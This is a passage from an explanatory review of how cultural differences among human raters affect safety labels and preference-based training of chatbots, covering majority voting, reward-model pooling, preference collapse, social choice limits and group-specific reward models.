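Americans and Brazilians considered the violent content worse, while Indonesians and Vietnamese considered the regulated goods worse. This is a group-by-item interaction.

The gaps could be even wider for individual kinds of content. The highest and lowest national ranks were 43 places apart for marijuana sales, and 45 places apart for both sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury. Countries agreed more about the extremes, and all eight ranked clickbait last or second to last.

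Ranks can make a disagreement look bigger than it is, because severity rose slowly through most of the list and steeply only near the top. In the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the American answers, each step up the list added about 3% to the severity, so moving up ten places raised it by only about a third. In the middle of the list, a few unusually large fines could therefore move an item many places. This affects the topic medians less than the ranks of single items.

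The eight rankings were also broadly similar. The correlations between countries ranged from .63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to .89, for India and the Philippines.

The remaining disagreements are evaluation differences. The survey told participants what each post contained, so they didn't have to decide whether something was a marijuana sale, only how bad it was. If a form asked only whether the post was "harmful", the same disagreement could look like a boundary difference.

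### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also counted the items that a company would mislabel as safe if it left out some cultures. To do this, they divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. Survival values center on economic and physical security, while self-expression values include tolerance and a say in public decisions.

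The researchers used the labels for each item to estimate the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They multiplied this by the probability that most people in each of the other quadrants would call it safe, and flagged the item as culturally sensitive if the result was above 0.5. They left out any quadrant with fewer than three raters for that item.

One flagged comment in D3CODE complained about how many decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. A post in CREHate praised Uganda's fight against homosexuality. In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters labelled it as hate, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant.

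The count also includes DICES-990, 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, while most such tasks use three to five. Raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias and misinformation. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses the data to test AI models, quotes a broader question about whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, so two raters who answer yes may be objecting to different things.

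The table gives the percentage of items the researchers flagged in each dataset and the percentage that remained when they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. DIVE contains AI-generated images, and NLPositionality contains possible hate speech. "Online harms" is the survey by Jiang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Average raters per item | Quadrants | Flagged | Flagged at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
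| DIVE | 32 | 4 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 52 | 2 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 26 | 3 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 18 | 4 | 11.1% | 0% |
| D3CODE | 30 | 4 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Online harms | 742 | 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The average across the six datasets is 10.5%, or 3.4% at the stricter threshold. The NLPositionality figure means very little because only nine of its items had enough raters and the researchers flagged one of them.

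In most of the datasets with rating scales, Saakyan and colleagues counted any rating above the lowest point as unsafe, so rating a D3CODE comment slightly offensive had the same effect as rating it extremely offensive. If people in one quadrant tend to avoid the bottom of the scale, that habit alone could get an item flagged.

For the online harms, the researchers set the threshold for "unsafe" at "very upsetting", because a lower one would have classified every item as unsafe. They flagged only two of the 66 harms, even though countries ranked many of the harms very differently. People can disagree about which of two harms is worse and still put both on the same side of the threshold.

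### How many of these items are due to chance?

The rule would flag some items even if culture made no difference. The estimates that follow are not from the paper. Suppose there are four quadrants with three raters each, and 20% of people in every quadrant would call a certain item unsafe. The rule flags the item if, by chance, two of the three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of the other nine do. It also flags the item if all three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and at most one of the other nine does.

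The probability of one or the other is about 6.5%. In a dataset made up entirely of such items, sampling alone would produce more than half of the 10% that Saakyan and colleagues found. The stricter threshold flags an item only if all three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and nobody else does, and the probability of that is about 0.4%.

The real datasets have more raters per quadrant. An even split would give about eight in D3CODE and DIVE, 26 in DICES-990 and nearly 250 in the survey of online harms, but the actual splits are uneven. D3CODE had enough raters in the secular, survival quadrant for only 1,265 of its 4,453 usable comments. In CREHate, Australia, Britain and the United States share a quadrant, so a typical post has 15 raters there and five in each of the other two quadrants.

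Using more raters does not always reduce false alarms. If 20% of people in every country would call each post hateful, the rule would flag about 8.5% of posts by chance with CREHate's number of raters. It actually flagged 11.1%. With 26 raters in each of two quadrants, as in DICES-990, it would flag almost nothing at 20%. But if half the people in both countries would call a conversation unsafe, the rule would flag it about 32% of the time, because one sample can easily land above half and the other below. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how many items are close to an even split.

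In DICES-990, the rule flagged 107 conversations that only the Indian raters found unsafe and 23 that only the American raters did. Chance is not a good explanation for this gap, because sampling error alone should produce about equal numbers.

Greater strictness among Indian raters could explain most of the imbalance. The researchers estimate that a majority of the Indian group would call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, compared with 127 for a majority of the American group. If Indian raters are somewhat stricter about everything, only the Indian group will call borderline conversations unsafe. Greater strictness in India can't explain the 23 conversations that only the American group found unsafe, so these are better candidates for a boundary difference, though some are probably due to chance.

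## What pooling does to labels that rest on different boundaries

In DICES-990, the Indian raters found some conversations unsafe that the American raters found safe, and vice versa. A company training a chatbot on such data usually needs one label or score per item, so it has to combine the raters' answers. It can take a majority vote, average the ratings, or fit one reward model to everyone's choices.

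### Majority vote and the mean

The invented groups A and B illustrate how a majority vote affects a boundary difference. About 96% of group A call killing a person immoral, and 11% call spitting on the street immoral. In group B, the figures are 34% and 69%. The table shows the results for three large pools that mix the two groups in different proportions.

| Pool | Call killing immoral | Call spitting immoral | Majority label "immoral" |
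|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 77% | 28% | Killing only |
| 30% A, 70% B | 53% | 52% | Both |
| 10% A, 90% B | 41% | 63% | Spitting only |

In the first and third pools, the vote reproduces the larger group's labels, with no sign that the other group exists. In the second pool, the winning label is "immoral" for both acts, which is not the usual pair of answers in either group. Nearly everyone in group A and a third of group B call killing immoral, while most of group B and a few people in group A call spitting immoral.

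An average keeps more information because it also reflects how severe each rater thinks an act is. In the first pool, the average severity is 7.1 for killing and 3.6 for spitting. A rater who gave harm a weight of 0.69 and incivility a weight of 0.31 would give these scores, but nobody in the pool has those weights.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Ten raters who all choose 3 out of 5 produce the same average as five who choose 1 and five who choose 5. People who use the ends of the scale also have more influence on the average than people who avoid them. If seven raters give a comment 2 and three who find it vile give it 5, the average is 2.9. If those three find it just as vile but avoid extreme answers, they might give it 4, and the average falls to 2.6.

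### One reward model for everyone

Preference pairs avoid that last problem, since a rater's response style cancels out when they only choose between two replies. To turn the choices into scores, reward models normally use the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The predicted chance that a rater chooses reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is 1 point ahead, and 88% if A is 2 points ahead. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. With two replies and plenty of data, the resulting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to A.

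Suppose a company asks many raters to compare the two replies in the kitchen case, the plain one ("it was me, no trouble") and the modest denial. Of these raters, 70% think like Claire and choose the plain reply nine times in ten. The other 30% think like Lin and choose it two times in ten. Across the whole pool, the plain reply wins 69% of the time:

(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69

The score gap is ln(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.80. If the company had fitted a separate reward model to each group, the plain reply would have been 2.20 points ahead among raters like Claire and 1.39 points behind among raters like Lin.

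A pool in which every rater mildly prefers the plain reply and chooses it 69% of the time would also produce a gap of 0.80. The reward model cannot distinguish this pool from the divided one, because its data don't show who made each choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the preferences of a "mythical user", the single imaginary person who would best explain everyone's choices.

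The company could tell the two pools apart by asking the same raters twice, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with their students. If a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, people in the uniform pool would repeat their choice about 57% of the time, and people in the divided pool about 78%. But the standard formula doesn't use this information even when the company has it.

### What training does with a small gap

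A trace of the conflict remains in the reward model, since 0.80 is a much smaller lead than 2.20. The next stage of training can remove it. The chatbot learns to produce replies with high scores, and developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, so that the chatbot doesn't end up writing strange text that happens to score well. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the result for two replies is:

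new odds = starting odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this relationship in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to show how divided preferences turn into nearly uniform replies. The table applies the relationship to the kitchen case, assuming the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply at first.

| Penalty weight | How often the chatbot gives the plain reply |
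|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% |

The chatbot matches the raters' split when the weight is 1, but at 0.1 the odds become e^8, or about 3,000 to 1, and the modest reply almost never appears. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version of this "preference collapse". Without any penalty, the chatbot would give the majority's reply every time, even if the raters split 51 to 49. With a weight of 0.1, that same split would lead it to give the majority's reply only about 60% of the time.

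Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If everyone mildly prefers the plain reply and chooses the other one only when tired or distracted, the chatbot should give the plain reply every time. In the divided pool, the same training gives people like Lin a reply they would reject eight times in ten.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the plain reply 1% of the time, training with a penalty weight of 1 would raise this to about 2%, while a weight of 0.1 would raise it to 97%. A heavy penalty therefore keeps the model close to where it started, while a light one lets it move further towards the reply preferred by the larger group of raters. Starting models often give the two replies very unequal probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, it usually strongly favoured one of the two, perhaps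 because longer replies are less probable as a whole.

In practice, developers often stop training before the chatbot reaches the best possible score, which leaves more variety in its replies than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues also point out that reward models rarely estimate preferences accurately, and that the penalty weight may partly correct the scores, which would make its effect smaller than the table suggests.

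*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a group's influence on a pooled reward model grows with its share of the data. In the kitchen case the effect is abrupt. If 30% of the raters thought like Claire instead of 70%, the plain reply would win 41% of the comparisons, and a chatbot trained with a weight of 0.1 would give it less than 3% of the time. The plain reply becomes the more likely one once people like Claire make up more than about 43% of the pool. A decision about which raters to recruit could therefore determine what the chatbot tells everyone, even if nobody thought of it as a decision about lying.

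### Which reply wins when there are several

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data omit something that affects raters' choices, such as which group each rater belongs to, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. With more than two replies, a pooled reward model therefore doesn't necessarily favour the one that most people want. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

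For example, a chatbot might also suggest a vague answer to the manager's question, such as "oh, it just needed a quick wipe". Suppose 60% of raters like the plain reply best, then the vague one, then the denial. The other 40% like the vague reply best, then the denial, then the plain one. The table shows how many raters prefer the reply in each row to the one in each column.

| Reply | Over plain | Over vague | Over denial | Average |
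|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Vague | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Denial | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The vague reply gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the plain one. This may be good, because nobody ranks the vague reply last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say that Borda count tends to favour compromises over replies that some people love and others hate. The classic objection is that it also favours bland replies over distinctive ones.

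The company could get a different winner from the same raters by taking a majority vote on each pair first and fitting the reward model to the results, a step that looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many of these votes they win. The plain reply wins two, the vague reply one and the denial none, so the chatbot learns to give the plain reply.

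Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the comparison. If the company drops the denial, which every rater ranks below the vague reply, the plain reply beats the vague one by 60% to 40%. The plain reply would also win if the chatbot generated four versions of the vague reply that raters liked equally well, because each version would average 58% and the plain reply 60%. Since chatbots often phrase the same answer in many ways, scores can depend on how many paraphrases end up in the data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a result showing that developers can correct for this by giving comparisons different weights.

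Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% who want the plain reply pretended to like the vague one least, the vague reply's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and the plain reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. A paid rater who sees a few isolated pairs probably couldn't plan this, but an organised group of users who send feedback might.

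### Limits from social choice theory

These problems are familiar from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Its best-known result, Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, covers methods that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. No such method can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options only by how people rank those two. Borda count violates the last condition, as the dropped denial shows.

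Gârbacea draws from Arrow's theorem the general lesson that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values. The theorem does not apply directly to reward models, as Gârbacea acknowledges, because it deals with rankings of separate options, while a reward model fits continuous scores to choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

Reward models that give each reply a single score also cannot represent some pooled preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies, from best to worst, as plain, vague, denial; a third rank them vague, denial, plain; and a third rank them denial, plain, vague. Two thirds then prefer plain to vague, two thirds prefer vague to denial, and two thirds prefer denial to plain. No set of scores can reproduce this circle of majority preferences, called a Condorcet cycle, because each reply would need a higher score than the next all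 the way round. The Bradley-Terry formula would give all three replies the same score, as if raters had no preference.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle. They also found that, under a broad family of assumptions about how people rank replies, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows, even with just three raters. This may matter less in practice than it seems to, since a cycle among a hundred replies could involve only mediocre ones. Their second result is more troubling. Under similar assumptions, there is usually no reply that a majority prefers to every other, so "what most raters want" often doesn't identify a single reply.

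A pooled reward model may even contradict a preference that all raters share. This can't happen if the model can give each reply any score, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that it can happen when the score is a weighted sum of a few features of the reply. The proof uses two almost identical replies, one of which every rater prefers, and shows that the best fit to the rest of the data ranks them in the wrong order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that such a model can also contradict the majority when raters compare every pair equally often. Modern reward models are much more flexible, so the problem may be rarer in practice.

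### Strong preferences and weak ones

Claire took 3 points off the modest reply for lying, so she scored it 5 and the plain one 6. Lin saw no lie and scored them 8 and 6. Averaging their scores favours the modest reply by 6.5 to 6, because Lin's preference is stronger. If their choices are recorded as preference pairs instead, they cancel out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which this loss matters more. A company trains a chatbot to advise American high school students on university admissions, and asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the money may never hear about it. Mentioning the grants would have had a higher average rating if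 the poorer students' ratings had shown how much they cared.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how bad this can get. They compare the average satisfaction a trained chatbot provides with the best average any single chatbot could have provided, and call the ratio "distortion". In their model, each user's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and users are more likely to choose the reply they like better when the difference is large.

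Their main argument rests on a case like this one. A special reply fully satisfies one fifth of users (1), who get nothing from the ordinary replies (0). The other four fifths get a little from each ordinary reply (0.1) and nothing from the special one. Suppose users pick a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99% of the time. The first group almost always chooses the special reply, and the second group, which has only a weak preference, chooses it 38% of the time. Overall, the special reply wins half of its comparisons, as every ordinary reply does, yet its average satisfaction is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others.

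If each user makes only one comparison, nothing in the data identifies the special reply. At this level of consistency, Gölz and colleagues show that no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. For RLHF without a drift penalty, they could prove a guarantee of only about 16%. When the chatbot must stay close to its starting model, RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as users become more consistent, but another method, Nash learning, keeps the 40% guarantee.

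These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. They found that even the worst-served group could have been only 28% more satisfied on average with a choice made for it. They also describe a limit that better data would not remove. If half of all users want only reply A and the other half want only reply B, any chatbot that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them on average.

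All these calculations assume that one person's satisfaction of 1 equals another's. Ratings are a doubtful way to compare satisfaction because people differ in how they use rating scales (their response styles), and choices lose much of the information about how strong a preference is. Giving extra weight to strong preferences is also risky, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, because the people with the most extreme views would then have the most influence.

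### When pooling helps

Much of the disagreement among raters is noise, and pooling is good at removing it. Suppose raters share a standard but each applies it correctly only 70% of the time. A majority of five raters will be right 84% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 95% of the time. In CREHate, five labels per post were not enough to remove the noise, and even random groups of five raters disagreed on many posts.

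Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved a result in favour of pooled reward models. The models' scores rank replies by average satisfaction if the missing information affects all replies in the same random way. This condition is plausible for tiredness or careless reading, but not for a boundary difference, which lowers particular replies for one group but not for another.

Collecting more labels doesn't show the company whether its raters share a standard or are divided. In the divided pool, where 69% of choices go to the plain reply, a majority of fifteen raters picks it about 94% of the time. That is nearly as decisive as the result for raters who share a standard, but in the divided pool extra raters only make it more certain that the larger group's preference wins.

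When raters answer different questions, pooling their answers can produce a standard that matches neither question. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer 4% of the time, one trained on the helpfulness choices 52% of the time, and one trained on both 25% of the time. The company in this case knew that it had asked two questions, but a company that asks raters about "lying" or "offensive" replies may not realize that raters who draw the boundaries of those words differently are answering different questions.

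A single standard also has practical advantages. Users can learn what to expect, outsiders can check whether the chatbot behaves as its developer promised, and nobody has to guess a user's culture. Gârbacea wants chatbots to learn individual preferences, but accepts that this could trap people in filter bubbles and make them easier to manipulate. She would keep the same safety limits for everyone. Pooling is easiest to defend for rules like these limits, where a company needs one answer and can say openly whose judgement it follows.

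### Several acceptable replies in Malaysia

A forced choice between replies assumes that one of them is better. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked what would happen if raters could accept as many as they liked. One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. The better answer depends on what a person counts as Malaysia.

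The researchers wrote prompts based on discussions in Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three AI models each wrote a reply to every prompt. The models were told to agree, disagree or take a balanced view, but they didn't always do so. Twenty Malaysians took part, with three people assigned to judge the replies to each of the 107 prompts in the final data. They marked each reply as acceptable or not and briefly explained why.

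For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters. Choosing a single winner for each prompt would therefore discard replies that a majority had accepted. Chua and colleagues conclude that single-winner pooling identifies the most widely accepted reply but misses the range of replies that people consider valid.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. The following check is not from the study. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. Suppose they had accepted each reply at random with that probability, without reading it. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given reply would be:

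0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72

The chance that this happens for at least two of the three replies to a prompt would be:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.80

If raters had accepted replies at random, about 86 of the 107 prompts would therefore be expected to show this result, and the study found 85. The result shows that these raters accepted replies readily and that two votes out of three is an easy threshold to meet. On its own, it is not evidence that they interpreted the replies through different cultural frames.

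Chua and colleagues tested whether raters were accepting replies indiscriminately. They found no clear relationship between how many replies a person accepted and how often the others agreed with those acceptances. But random acceptance would produce the same result. At least one of the other two raters would accept the same reply about 88% of the time, giving it a majority, regardless of how many replies the first rater accepted.

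The study also reports that one model's replies won for 57 prompts, compared with 36 and 14 for the other two, even though all three had similar numbers of majority-accepted replies (79, 80 and 73). Ties may explain part of that lead, because for 44 of the prompts no single reply had the most acceptances and the winner depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

The raters' written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons for their answers and weren't accepting replies at random. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three raters accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation into local culture rather than a personal insult. For another, about using Malay in a private company, two raters accepted a less popular reply because it explained the tension between national identity and business norms.

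However, the researchers published only four of these cases and chose them as illustrations. Some of the reasons, such as "gives realistic options", could come from a satisfied reader anywhere. The explanations also don't show that raters from different backgrounds accepted different replies. Nine of the participants were Chinese Malaysians, five were Malay, two were Indian and four belonged to indigenous groups. The researchers assigned prompts to them at random, so most prompts had too few raters from any one group to compare the groups.

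## What reaches the trained model, and methods that keep groups apart

In theory, a chatbot trained on pooled ratings should end up with the preferences of the larger group of raters, often in exaggerated form. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by controlling whose answers went into the training data.

They took American survey questions whose most common answer differs between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They paraphrased each question 25 times and built eleven training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then used these sets to train three language models that had previously been trained only on general text, and counted how often each model's answers matched each group's.

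The models exaggerated the majority group's share of the training answers. When 70% of those answers came from one group, models that answered directly tended to give that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions. They also favored that group's answers, though less strongly, on questions the training hadn't covered. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the mix in the training data.

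Only the mix changed between training sets, so it must have caused the difference. The effect on a commercial chatbot is harder to estimate because Liu and colleagues left out every question on which the two groups gave the same answer and treated each group's most common answer as the whole group's view.

### Models trained on different people's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filter, so some of the replies were vile. Each person rated five replies, marking on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful. The researchers trained seven small models on ratings from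 different groups and had an AI judge score the results.

Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic replies than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These gaps are small compared with the effect of training itself. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models.

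The study provides little evidence about the effect of country. Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings, and raters in the two countries didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

It also doesn't show that the groups had different category boundaries. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women, but this is an average over all the replies, so it measures strictness. For training, the researchers paired the replies and treated the better-rated one as the winner. Strictness cancels out if one person rated both replies, but since each person rated only five replies, many pairs probably combined two people's ratings.

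In one seemingly backwards result, Black and conservative raters gave replies higher marks for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps the generous ratings left less for training to correct. Or these raters may mean something different by "emotionally aware", and scores from the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, may reflect a boundary closer to the one liberal and White raters use. Human experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time on 50 replies, but that doesn't show that each group of raters would have.

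Ali and colleagues also compared ways to handle disagreement among raters. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed for 85% of the replies. The table shows how much each approach lowered the toxicity score.

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority answer | 0.158 |
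| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views, but data loss and random tie-breaking explain the results more simply. Using only unanimous replies discards about 85% of the data. Three raters choosing among five answers often produce no majority. The researchers broke these ties at random, which may be why the majority vote did little better than a single rater. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges everyone's views into one number.

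The outcome measure also relies on a single standard of toxicity, so a lower score from the judge doesn't show that raters who disagreed with the majority would prefer the new replies.

Scales with more points also lowered toxicity more, by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. However, the researchers converted the five-point answers to make the shorter scales, and they dropped all the neutral answers from the yes-or-no version, so that version had less data as well as less detail.

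### Replies that raters never see

Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. If a chatbot always suggests some version of "it was me" in the kitchen case, raters like Lin can choose between phrasings but can't show that they would prefer a modest denial.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that this happens often. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips. For most prompts, two replies reflected contrasting values, either traditional and secular or survival and self-expression. The third was balanced, and the fourth was a chatbot's ordinary reply.

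The researchers gave each person a score from 0 to 1 on both contrasts. In every country, the scores centred on "balanced" and spread in all directions. The researchers then scored 21 AI models on their replies to the same prompts. In English, all the models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expression side, in a region that contained only 41% of the American participants' scores.

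Some of the spread among people may be noise. If the two contrasts were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts for each. Someone who picked at random among the three written replies would then score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 (these estimates are not from the study). A group of such people would also centre on "balanced" and scatter in all directions. Asking people the same questions twice would show how much of the spread reflects stable preferences.

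The evidence about the models' replies doesn't depend on the survey. To get replies for raters to compare, companies usually run a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one, and 30% included one that reflected survival values. More randomness didn't reliably raise these percentages, because a model can word the same advice in many ways.

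Their solution is to have one model write all four replies together, with an instruction that the replies should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, since including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply to 53%.

To see whether this matters for training, the researchers tried to teach two models each of the four values. An AI judge picked the reply in each set that best fitted the value, and the researchers trained the models on those choices. With ordinary replies, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied replies, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. Replies from one model asked for variety also worked much better than ordinary replies from 21 different models.

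The same judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from varied replies, but not that real users would be happier. The variety of the replies also depends on what the model has learned about how people's values differ. If it hasn't learned that some people consider a modest denial truthful, it may never produce one.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how preferences divide on a single prompt.

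### The morals of stories in 14 languages

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, found a similar lack of variety when people and models interpreted stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for 588 in all. Several AI models did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

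The researchers found that morals from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar in meaning across languages than morals from people. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

People's morals hardly varied by culture either. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those written by two people in the same language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Most of the human variety was therefore between individuals. Asking a model for 14 morals is more like asking one person 14 times than asking 14 people, so the uniformity of its answers may reflect a lack of individual variety more than a lack of cultural variety.

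In a separate survey, readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own culture to morals written by people from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. A widely acceptable answer can please most readers even if few of them would have written it.

### Pretraining or preference training?

Zhang's team and Wu and Piper tested finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training made the replies so alike. The cause could be pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or a later stage. One clue is that the models could write traditional replies when someone asked for variety, so they had evidently learned about other values, even though their default replies didn't reflect them.

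In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with four models that had only been pretrained and tested them repeatedly during the later stages of training. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and another AI model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The biggest changes came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. One dataset consisted of real conversations with an older OpenAI chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides. After the researchers trained one model on these conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on different examples, the share of neutral answers rose by only one point and the share of supportive answers rose by 15.

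The next stage, training on preference pairs, did little to change these values according to Bhatia and colleagues, but their figures are more mixed. On three topics, one training method shifted the share of any kind of answer by at most 13 points, while another raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia's team attributes the generally weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected replies usually expressed almost the same values. When they built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training did change the models' answers. Zhang's team also found that ordinary replies were too alike to teach a model anything about values.

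Liu and colleagues found that the order of training matters too. They first used supervised fine-tuning to give models a strong leaning towards one party. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers removed that leaning. Preference training on an even mix changed it little, and only a clear majority of opposing answers brought a strongly partisan model back to the middle. A company that recruits a balanced set of raters for the last stage may therefore not undo a leaning the model acquired earlier.

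These two studies show that later training can quickly change a model's values, whatever it learned in pretraining. Neither study measured the effect of pretraining itself or compared raters from different countries. It is still unknown how much of the uniformity that Zhang and colleagues found comes from raters' preferences.

### A reward model for each group

The simplest way for a company to keep groups apart is to sort its raters, for example by country, and train a separate reward model on each group's preference pairs. The company can then train a separate chatbot for each group, or pick the reply that the reward model for the user's group scores highest. Either way, it has to know or guess the user's group.

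In the kitchen case, the model for people like Claire would favour the plain reply, and the one for people like Lin would favour the modest denial. Because each model can rank replies differently, this method can represent a boundary difference between groups, but it still pools everyone within a group.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, refine this approach for countries with few raters. They start with a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, and adapt it to one country in three steps:

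1. The global model scores both replies in every preference pair from that country.
2. The researchers discard pairs on which the global model already agrees with the rater, since these have little to teach it about the country.
3. They train the model on the remaining pairs, giving less weight to those on which it disagrees most strongly with the rater.

The weight of each pair is:

weight = e^((global score of preferred reply − global score of rejected reply) / β), up to a maximum of 1

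The setting β controls how fast the weight falls. Suppose β is 1 and a rater prefers the modest denial. If the global model scores the plain reply 0.80 points higher, the pair gets a weight of 0.45. If it scores the plain reply 2.20 points higher, the weight falls to 0.11.

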